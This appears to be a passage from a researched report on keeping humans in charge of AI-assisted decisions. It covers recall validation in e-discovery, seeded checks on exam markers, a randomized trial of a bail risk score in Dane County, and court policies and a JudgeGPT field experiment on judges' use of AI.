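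In a common form of technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label documents as responsive or not. The software learns from these labels and moves the unread documents it rates most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. The lawyers stop when few responsive documents turn up, and the documents they never read form the discarded set.

The main measure of success is recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are responsive. Lawyers often estimate recall by drawing an elusion sample, a random sample of the discarded documents, to see how many responsive ones the software missed.

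This method checks the software but assumes the lawyers' labels are correct. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, a professional association for e-discovery specialists, shows the effect of this assumption in a hypothetical case involving 5 million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive documents in the sample | Estimated responsive documents in the group |
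|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers labelled responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Lawyers labelled not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

With the elusion sample alone, recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups shows that the lawyers wrongly rejected about 300,000 documents, and recall falls to 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. The article's author has advised plaintiffs, who usually want stricter validation, and he chose the numbers to make a point. But he cites a 2024 study of a real collection in which elusion samples overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons.

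The same mistake is easy to make in grading. A faculty that sends 60 doubtful scripts to examiners and then samples only the 140 that nobody read assumes that the examiners graded the 60 correctly. It should sample both groups.

### What happened when an expert checked the whole collection

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared Relativity aiR, a review tool based on a language model, with an older machine-learning workflow in which contract lawyers made the final decision. The 45,004 documents came from a public archive on the opioid industry. Based on an elusion sample, which checks documents the software has excluded, the older software's estimated recall (the share of responsive documents it found) was 100%. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without seeing the earlier results, and found 73 responsive ones. The older workflow had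 found 47 of them, a recall of 64%. The contract lawyers had seen most of the other 26 and rejected them.

The language model found 64 of the 73, a recall of 88%, with nobody filtering its selections. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that this compares a tool working alone with one whose results people had filtered. If the contract lawyers' labels filter the language model's selections too, its recall falls to 59.5%, so the human check removed many documents that the expert would have kept. Some filtering was still needed, because the expert considered only 29% of the language model's selections responsive.

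Cormack and Grossman developed some of the rival methods in their comparison, but their point about the human filter does not depend on those methods. They also warn against treating the expert as infallible. The expert and the contract lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either considered responsive. In earlier studies, agreement was 16% to 35% between different professionals, and 60% to 81% when one expert judged the same documents twice. A validation sample, whether of documents or essay grades, can measure agreement only with the person who labels it.

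The figures are also less precise than a sample of 1,000 suggests. Recall depends only on the 73 responsive documents, so the 95% confidence interval for the language model's recall runs from 78% to 94%. A faculty that wants to know how many failing scripts an AI passes has the same problem, because most scripts in a random sample will deserve to pass.

### What courts have accepted

Courts require a search to be reasonable and proportionate to the case, not perfect, and they usually let the side producing the documents choose its method. But some have insisted on proper validation. In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation, a defendant proposed to leave documents that had gone through quality control out of its recall sample. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025), the judge feared that the result would be opaque and potentially unreliable. The court ordered samples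 from the full set but declined to fix in advance the point at which the review could stop. A court had also ordered samples from the full set in *Broiler Chicken* in 2018, with the same three sample sizes as in the invented case.

The older software learns from lawyers' labels, while a language model follows a written prompt that describes what counts as responsive. Today's General Counsel's *Generative AI for Document Review* therefore recommends testing the prompt on small samples, with help from subject experts, before running the full review. The final estimate of recall needs a fresh sample, because recall will look too high on the documents lawyers used to revise the prompt. Nagl similarly asks that an AI grader be tested on different work from that used to calibrate it.

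People disagree about whether such figures are enough. At a mock hearing in March 2026, the judge accepted language-model review based on its recall and precision. Cameron (2026), who was in the audience, wrote in *Comment* that relying on those familiar numbers was the problem. He noted that no court had yet ruled on the question.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn used Relativity aiR to decide which documents were responsive, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that people checked samples from each category of its results. The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of human reviewers, though they did not object to the tool itself. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the judge treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review and refused the request, partly because the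 plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production.

This puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because the figures they were refused are among the best ways to find a deficiency. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the ruling does not bind other courts, and the ruling depended partly on a disclosure protocol already in force in the case.

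LinkedIn also used search terms to narrow the documents before applying the AI, and the court allowed this. A recall estimate for the AI step alone would not count the responsive documents that the search terms had excluded. If search terms find 50% of the responsive documents and the AI finds 70% of those, the whole process finds only 35%.

Parties can agree to more disclosure than a court would order. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, they accepted a protocol that sets separate validation rules for generative AI and requires disclosure of the prompts. The e-discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger says it is the first such protocol she has seen and that she would never have agreed to it. There is no settled standard yet. The *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed in July in another case, shows the parties still arguing over how to validate technology-assisted review (TAR).

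### Testing the reviewers with seeded scripts

An institution that relies on human review also needs to know whether the reviewers are paying attention. British exam boards test their examiners with seeded checks. Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) describes how senior examiners choose some students' answers before marking starts, agree on a definitive mark for each, and set a tolerance around it. The board mixes these "seeds" in with the other answers an examiner marks. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds and can't see the definitive marks. Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's allocation, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016).

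Boards act on the results while marking is still going on, and can stop an examiner and pass the work to others. At the Welsh board WJEC, a stopped examiner discusses the problem with a senior colleague and then has to mark further items before returning to live marking, according to the board's *Marking quality assurance process*.

A law school would have to adapt seeding to test people who review AI grades, because an ordinary seed tests whether an examiner can grade an unmarked answer. A seed for reviewers would be an old script shown with a wrong grade proposed by the AI.

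At a rate of 5%, a professor with 200 scripts would see 10 seeds, which is too few to measure a catch rate precisely. If the professor corrects 6, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But 10 seeds are enough to expose someone who approves everything, because a reviewer with a true catch rate of 60% would miss all 10 only about once in 10,000 trials.

It is difficult to say what counts as a missed error in essay marking. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics an update* acknowledges that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, although the system treats only one as definitive. Dickens's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports that nearly half of English literature candidates did not receive the definitive grade on a given paper in Ofqual's 2016 study. Many of those grades may have been defensible. A test that plants only errors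 no reasonable examiner would accept is fairer but easier, so a good result does not prove that the reviewer would notice a subtle mistake.

### Who bears the errors that nobody finds

| Method | What it can put right | What it leaves undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Individual outputs that look doubtful or meet another trigger | Wrong outputs that look ordinary |
| Random sampling | A process with too many errors | Errors outside the sample |
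| Seeded checks | Reviewers who miss obvious errors | Errors in the real outputs |

In document review, the side that requested the documents suffers most of the harm when some are missed, but its opponent chooses the review method and holds the validation figures. The requesting side at least has lawyers who can negotiate a protocol or point out gaps. The law allows some documents to be missed because reading millions of them could cost more than the case is worth.

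A student has no such bargaining power, so the stakes of the exam matter more. In a practice exam they are low enough that a school could reasonably leave most scripts unread, if a person reads the doubtful ones and a sample of the rest, and the school tells the other students that no person has checked their grades.

On an exam that decides who can practise law, an unfair fail harms one candidate, who can't spread the loss across many exams as a company can across many documents. An undeserved pass harms future clients, who will never know that the grade was wrong and can't appeal it. Even a low error rate across the whole group doesn't make up for either harm. A faculty should therefore have an examiner read all of these scripts, and can use escalation to pick out those that need a second reading. Seeded checks are also most useful here, because requiring someone to read every script doesn't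 ensure that they read carefully.

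## How do judges respond to algorithmic risk scores?

A judge who sets bail hears every case, whereas a student's script can be graded without anyone reading it. But the judge can still give a risk score too much or too little weight. One US county showed the scores to its judicial officers in only half of its cases, so researchers can measure how much difference the scores made.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

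Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff look up a defendant's criminal history and enter it into a program with the defendant's age and current charge. The program weights these factors and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags defendants with an elevated risk of a new violent crime. Race and gender are not inputs, and nobody has to interview the defendant.

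A second formula combines the scores with local policy, state law and the county's resources to recommend conditions of release. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction can set its own second formula, so the same person could have identical scores in two counties and receive different recommendations. In this second step, the county makes a value judgment about how much risk justifies money bail.

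Risk assessment tools are much simpler than language models. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, reports that most tools in use rely on classical statistics rather than machine learning. They are only moderately accurate. In one set of studies the review cites, six pretrial tools had AUC values between .64 and .73. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later misses court or reoffends received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so .5 is no better than chance.

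The recommendation does not bind the judge, who may have information the program lacks, such as what happened during the alleged offence or whether the defendant has a job. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this information can help a judge predict better, but that irrelevant cues and fatigue also influence judges.

### What happened in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County and Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court. They randomized cases rather than judges. The commissioner (the official deciding bail), the prosecutor and the defence lawyer received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even.

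The commissioner chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of them. He told the researchers that the PSA was the best tool he had and he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on outcomes.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and co-authors, 2020) is an early analysis of the trial data. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis by the same research group, covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The table uses counts from the later paper's 2024 preprint.

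| | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond although the tool recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Cash bail although the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the PSA raised the commissioner's agreement with its recommendations by about 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10), which removed less than a fifth of the disagreements. Even with the printout, the commissioner overrode almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. The overall use of cash bail barely changed, because the PSA made decisions harsher for some defendants and more lenient for others.

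The first column also shows why agreement with a tool is weak evidence of its influence. The commissioner made the recommended decision in 70% of cases without knowing the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges followed the PSA 70% of the time when they had it, but that figure matches the cases in which they did not have it.

The score may matter most when a judge is undecided. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail for a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The official deciding bail called it "a close call", followed the PSA and ordered a signature bond.

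### Outcomes that nobody can observe

To find out whether the PSA improved decisions, researchers must know which decisions were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime if released on a signature bond.

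The records show false negatives but not false positives, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done with a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They cannot solve it by assuming that people given cash bail would have behaved like those given signature bonds, since the commissioner may have treated the two groups differently for a good reason that is missing from the data.

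Randomization gets around part of the problem. Because chance decided which cases came with a printout, the share of people who would stay out of trouble after a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of these people got either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was a false positive. Let *T* be the share of all cases with a correct signature bond and *F* the share with a false positive, with the subscript 1 for the group with the PSA and 0 for the group without it. Then

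*T*₁ + *F*₁ = *T*₀ + *F*₀, and so *F*₁ − *F*₀ = *T*₀ − *T*₁

Suppose that out of 1,000 cases in each group, 600 people without the PSA and 580 with it get signature bonds and stay out of trouble. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the group with the PSA must then have 20 more false positives, even though nobody knows the total in either group.

This reasoning assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the bail decision, which the trial did not fully guarantee. According to Greiner and colleagues, the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA in front of the defendant when announcing the decision. The printout could also change how closely the county supervised people after release. When the commissioner referred someone for supervision without setting a level, staff used the level on the printout, or their own judgment if there was none. A difference in new arrests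 could therefore reflect supervision rather than the bail decision.

### Why better information did not improve outcomes

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the overall error rate, false negatives or false positives between decisions made with and without the PSA. They present these results as an illustration of their method because the data were incomplete.

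The complete trial had similar results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. But the PSA did not significantly change the rate of new criminal activity (28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

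Some arithmetic shows why such a small change in decisions was unlikely to produce a visible change in outcomes. When a judge and a tool disagree about a yes-or-no decision, one of them is right. Let *m* be the share of all cases in which the judge gives way to the tool, and *q* the share of those cases in which the tool is right. The judge's error rate then falls by

*m*(2*q* − 1)

If the commissioner switched to the tool's recommendation in 5.6% of cases and the tool was right in 60% of them, the error rate would fall by about 1 percentage point. In the 1,891 cases, the margin of error on a difference in new arrests is roughly 4 percentage points either way. The partial data therefore rule out a large benefit or harm from the PSA, but not a small one.

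Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions would have given the commissioner few chances to prevent misbehavior by requiring cash bail.

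The second explanation also exposes a weakness in how Ben-Michael and colleagues define an error. They count cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again after a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. They acknowledge that considering the outcomes under both decisions would be better but would require stronger assumptions.

Greiner and colleagues found one clear effect of the PSA in the first year of data. The type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when the commissioner saw the printout. A defendant might value that consistency for its own sake, but consistent decisions can still be wrong, especially if the scores do a poor job of distinguishing high-risk from low-risk defendants.

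### Would the tool do better alone?

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results for the tool that the data allowed. When the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond, the records show whether the person was arrested again. When the tool recommended a signature bond and the commissioner required cash bail, as happened in about 9% of cases without the printout, nobody knows what would have happened under a signature bond.

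The PSA alone would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the commissioner's 25%, and it produced substantially more false positives. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone performs worse than the commissioner.

The strength of that conclusion depends on how bad each error is. Overall, the data clearly favour the commissioner only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the result is ambiguous, although no weighting that the researchers tried favoured the tool. If both errors are equally bad, cash bail counts as the better choice only for people who are more likely than not to be arrested again. Only 25% of people in the data were arrested again, so a tool that recommends cash bail more often will tend to look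 worse. Someone who cares much more about preventing crime would favour cash bail at a lower risk of arrest.

The commissioner was also less concerned with new arrests than with missed court dates. Wisconsin law limits bail to the amount needed to make the defendant appear in court, and Greiner and colleagues report that commissioners focused on the risk that the defendant would miss the next hearing. The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues also covers missed court dates, and for that outcome the PSA alone had a significantly higher error rate than the commissioner.

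The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a now outdated open language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too produced substantially more false positives than the commissioner.

Other algorithms might do better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. These estimates assume that courts follow the model, but the Dane County trial shows that real decisions can differ greatly from what an algorithm recommends.

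### What happened to the tools' influence over time

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011. The reform changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. Even this change faded as judges returned to their old habits. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes in the state could have affected the results, but it tracks a statewide policy over several years.

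Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar decline in Virginia, which introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges there often overrode the recommendations, and the tool's influence fell over time. In a tentative simulation, always following the recommendations would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending. By overriding the tool, judges gave up much of the intended reduction in imprisonment.

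A decline in the influence of risk scores can be good or bad. Judges may have learned where the tool goes wrong, or they may have stopped looking at it when the reform was no longer new. A falling rate of agreement between judges and the tool fits both explanations.

### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest that judges rely on them too much. They say this should ease fears of automation bias. The Greek teachers, by contrast, kept on average roughly half or more of the error in a wrong score.

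The evidence that risk scores have modest effects on judges' decisions is stronger than the evidence that judges don't over-rely on them. A judge who overrides many recommendations could still accept the wrong ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues separated cases where the PSA recommended cash bail from those where it did not, and found no significant evidence that the printout helped the commissioner override the recommendations correctly. Ruling out over-reliance would require evidence that judges notice when a score is wrong, which a low average effect does not provide.

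The Dane County results also describe mainly one person. Hanson liked the tool but paid more attention to its scores than to its recommendation, and another judge might do the reverse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. Some of the judges outperformed the algorithm when they used their discretion and others did worse, a difference that an average would hide. The judges who outperformed it were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct.

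Another objection is that the trial itself may have changed how the commissioner used the PSA. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that judges like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may ignore it in all of them, or start guessing it in the rest. Suppose a judge gives way to the score in 20% of disagreements when half the cases come with one, and in 30% when all of them do. A trial that shows the score in half the cases would then understate the tool's influence.

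The bias can also go the other way. Raji and Liu consider a judge who can respond to a limited number of high-risk warnings and pays less attention as they accumulate. Such a judge would follow the tool more in a trial than in full use. They simulated these patterns with the Dane County data, and the estimated effect changed substantially for some groups. The simulations show what would happen if judges behaved as assumed, but they don't show that Hanson behaved that way.

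But Hanson did say that as he became familiar with the PSA, he thought he got better at guessing what it would have shown in the cases without a printout. This supports the concern, because if he acted on those guesses, the two groups became more alike and the trial understated the tool's effect. Imai and co-authors tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test could detect only effects that depend on the order of the cases, not an effect of seeing the score half the time.

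They recommend showing the score to some judges in every case and to others in none. This would require many judges, because any two judges may differ in strictness. Dane County can no longer provide the comparison. A county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the summary of the trial's final results appeared.

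### Who benefits from overrides

Even if overrides do little on average, they can help some defendants and harm others. Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges in Virginia departed from the recommendation. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may explain the racial difference. Facts that the researchers could not see might also explain part of it, so the pattern justifies examining the overrides but doesn't prove why judges made them.

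The Dane County trial found no significant change in racial fairness, but it was less able to detect one in small groups such as non-white women, who made up only about 150 of the 1,891 cases. The finding also concerns only the effect of showing the PSA, so it does not show that the commissioner's decisions were fair to begin with.

### What a judge gains from a tool, and what reasons can add

A judge who ignores a risk score keeps full authority over the decision, but *m* in the formula above is then zero, and the tool can't correct any of the judge's mistakes. Following the tool more often helps only if it is right in more than half of the cases where the judge gives way, so the judge has to know when to do so. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the best simple rule was to show the PSA only when both scores were relatively high and the violence flag was on. This rule would have lowered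 the error rate by only 1 percentage point.

Requiring reasons for overrides is one way to improve them. In Dane County, the lawyers informally had to give these reasons. Hanson often asked prosecutors why they wanted something different from the recommendation, but they had usually received the printout only minutes before the hearing. Asking for reasons brings out facts that the tool lacks. It also makes the recommendation the default, which a lawyer with no time to prepare may find easier to accept.

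A rule requiring judges to give written reasons would have the same two effects. None of these studies tests whether such a rule makes overrides more accurate or only less frequent. To avoid discouraging overrides, a court should ask for a short reason whether or not the judge follows the tool. The reason should name a fact that the score does not include. A credible threat against a witness would be a better reason to override the PSA than "serious record," because the score already includes the defendant's record.

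Courts could then compare the reasons with what happened later, as Angelova and colleagues did with case records, and tell judges which reasons predict misconduct. But the selective labels problem applies here too. If a judge overrides the tool to release someone who is then arrested again, the mistake is visible, but if a judge overrides it to demand cash bail that the person can't pay, nobody can find out whether detention was necessary. A judge who learns only from visible mistakes will tend to become stricter, even if most of the mistakes are unnecessary detentions.

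## How do courts keep judges in charge of AI-assisted research and drafting?

A risk score gives a judge one number, and the judge still has to write the order and the reasons for it, but a language model can write both. A judge who is free to change every word of the model's draft may still sign it and leave the reasoning to the software.

The judiciary of England and Wales lets judges use AI but requires them to check whatever it produces. The High Court of Gujarat, in western India, bars AI from certain tasks even if a judge would check the result. UNESCO and the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) both published guidelines for courts in December 2025. Prince's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* describes the CEPEJ guidelines as a framework for introducing AI into the administration of justice. Neither set of guidelines binds national courts, so each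 judiciary still has to choose its own approach.

### England and Wales: check every output

In October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales published a position statement from Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI. Its central rule, according to Legal Cheek, is that the judge responsible for the work must review, verify and approve everything an AI tool contributes. That judge remains fully accountable. AI tools must not decide a case or replace the judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. A central steering group oversees all new tools and pilots and handles concerns about them.

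Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the pilots range from summarising documents to transcription. Alongside the statement, judges have more practical guidance, last updated in October 2025. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, a law firm's note on the guidance, reports that it describes AI as potentially helpful for administrative tasks and summarising long texts, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis.

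The argument for this design is that judges spend much of their time on work that isn't judging. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice, predicted in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that AI would deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told a parliamentary committee that the plan was for AI to do "the laundry so that judges can do the art", as reported in Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026).

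In 2023 Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment, and explained that he already knew the answer and could tell whether ChatGPT's was acceptable. Judges in that position have what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because they know enough to spot a mistake.

But some of the uses that the English judiciary encourages don't meet Birss's condition. A judge who asks for a summary of 800 pages to avoid reading them can't tell whether it leaves out an important letter. A fabricated citation is easier to catch, since anyone can look it up. The guidance therefore seems to be based more on how often AI makes an error than on how hard the error is to find. The duty to verify every output covers both tasks, but checking the citation would take the judge a few minutes, while checking the summary would take perhaps two days.

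### Gujarat: keep AI out of the decision

The Gujarat High Court's AI policy, released on 4 April 2026, covers judges, court staff, legal assistants, interns and volunteers in the High Court and the district courts, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat High Court releases strict policy on use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The policy bars them from using AI for decisions, judicial reasoning, drafting substantive orders, preparing judgments, or considering bail and sentences. National Herald's *Gujarat HC bars AI from judicial decision-making, drafting of orders and judgments* adds the evaluation of evidence. Scroll, citing the legal news site Bar and Bench, reports that the ban applies even if a judge reviews the output.

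The Gujarat High Court bars AI from decision-making and judgment drafting but allows it for legal research, translation and administration. ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026) reports that the aim is to improve the speed and quality of justice without replacing judicial reasoning. Judges and court officers are personally liable for AI-assisted outputs, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court bans use of AI by judges, court staff*.

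The court's Chief Justice, Sunita Agarwal, defended the policy in May as a way to prevent anything that might erode public trust or make decisions vulnerable, LiveLaw reports. The research on reviewers offers another argument for the policy. The Greek teachers left much of a wrong score in place even though they had a list of the correct answers, and a judge has no such list for a bail decision. If people can't be relied on to correct a bad draft, a court can protect the decision by keeping AI drafts away from the judge.

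| Task | England and Wales | Gujarat |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Guidance warns against it | Allowed |
| Drafting a judgment | Judge must review the text, and AI must not displace the judge's reasoning | Barred |
| Bail or sentencing | AI must not determine the outcome | Barred, even as advice |
| Responsibility for the output | The judge | The judge or court officer, personally |

The English courts are more permissive than Gujarat overall but more cautious about research, which can shape a decision as much as drafting does. Gujarat's ban on AI drafting doesn't prevent incomplete research from influencing a judge. If a tool finds five cases in which courts refused bail and misses the two in which they granted it, a judge who writes every word of the order may still be led to refuse bail.

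The ban's scope is also unclear. *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026) lists drafting assistance among the permitted uses, while the ban covers "substantive" orders. An order that merely adjourns a hearing is probably outside the ban, but one that adjourns it for three months while the defendant stays in jail is harder to classify.

The Punjab and Haryana High Court has avoided that difficulty with a broader ban. According to News Arena India, it told its judicial officers not to use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for judgments or legal research, and warned that it would act against anyone who did. The Supreme Court of India has since published draft rules that would create a national body and an AI committee at each of the 25 High Courts. LiveLaw's *Governing AI In Indian Courts* (2026) predicts friction with courts,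 such as Gujarat's, that already have their own policy.

A ban on AI could also keep people waiting longer for judgments. India has about 50 million pending cases, according to Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts*, and people who wait years for a judgment are worse off even if a human writes every word of it. Whether a ban is worth the delay depends on how much time AI would save and whether judges who use it stay in control. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Pakistan.

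### The JudgeGPT experiment in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, from 118 district courts. All had volunteered for a programme run by the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges.

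The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model family, which is now several generations old. When a judge enters a question, the system searches about 128,000 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes by keyword. It adds the ten best-matching passages to the question and produces an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources. The model also receives hidden instructions to cite only the cases it has been given.

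| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work and check its answers |
| Access only | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Both courses had six lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summaries and drafting with JudgeGPT while repeatedly checking its answers against the sources. The groups were unequal in size because the Academy wanted as many judges as possible to get the full package.

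Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. After 40 weeks, judges with this training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for judges with access only. Mehmood and colleagues describe this as a fourfold effect. Some of the extra prompts were for course assignments that required the tool, but the gap kept growing long after the three-week course ended.

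The control group's results are just as informative for a court considering a ban on AI. Its judges had no access to JudgeGPT, yet 55% of them said in the follow-up survey that they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Detection software, which makes mistakes, also classified about 15% of the text in their judgments as AI-generated. Pakistan had not banned AI, and a ban might have reduced these figures. But a court that provides no tool can't assume that its judges use none, and it has no record of what they type into a public chatbot.

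### What the judges asked the tool to do

JudgeGPT did keep such a record. The researchers had a language model sort the conversations by task. The table gives the average across 805 judges.

| What the judge asked for | Share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| An explanation of a legal concept or procedure | 40% |
| Improvements to existing text | 17% |
| New text, such as a draft order | 15% |
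| Relevant statutes or cases | 12% |
| How to decide a particular case | 8% |
| A summary of a document, or answers about it | 4% |
| Anything else | 5% |

A second classification bears more directly on who decides. In about 17% of conversations, the judge had already decided what the output should be and wanted help producing it. In about 18%, the judge handed over a substantial part of the work by asking for the right outcome, the reasoning, or an opinion or order with little guidance beyond the facts. For example, one judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. Another described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

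Gujarat's policy would forbid both of these questions. The English statement is harder to apply because it depends on what the judge does with the answer. A judge who has already decided to grant bail and wants to test that view could enter the same prompt as a judge who has no view and copies the answer, but only the first is still in charge.

Targeted training shifted judges' use of the tool towards improving and summarising text, which the course had taught as valuable, low-risk uses, and away from open legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent an answer and the judge has more to check. Trained judges were also more likely to decide first and then use the tool to carry out the decision. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that training encouraged uses that leave judges in control.

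These are changes in shares, though, and trained judges used the tool far more. Open questions made up about 40% of the average judge's conversations, and most judges in the data had targeted training. If that share also holds for prompts, 200 prompts from a trained judge would include about 80 open legal questions, while judges given only access to the tool sent fewer than 50 prompts in total. By the same rough estimate, a trained judge handed substantial work to the tool about 36 times in 40 weeks. Training can therefore make each use safer on average and still increase the number of risky uses.

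The logs also can't show whether a judge who asked for a draft order rewrote it completely or signed it unread. To find out, a court would have to compare the tool's draft with the final order and establish whether the judge had read the file.

### How much faster did the courts work?

Pakistan's courts record resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined the first trained group, in March 2024. By the end of that year, districts with a larger share had resolved more cases than expected from their earlier records. At the median share, about 20%, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved about $38.50, mainly because the courts would otherwise have needed more judges.

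The estimate is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3%, each must have resolved about 32% more cases. They sent the tool about five prompts a week and did not report longer hours or a heavier workload. A few good prompts may have saved a lot of time, for example by producing templates that judges reused.

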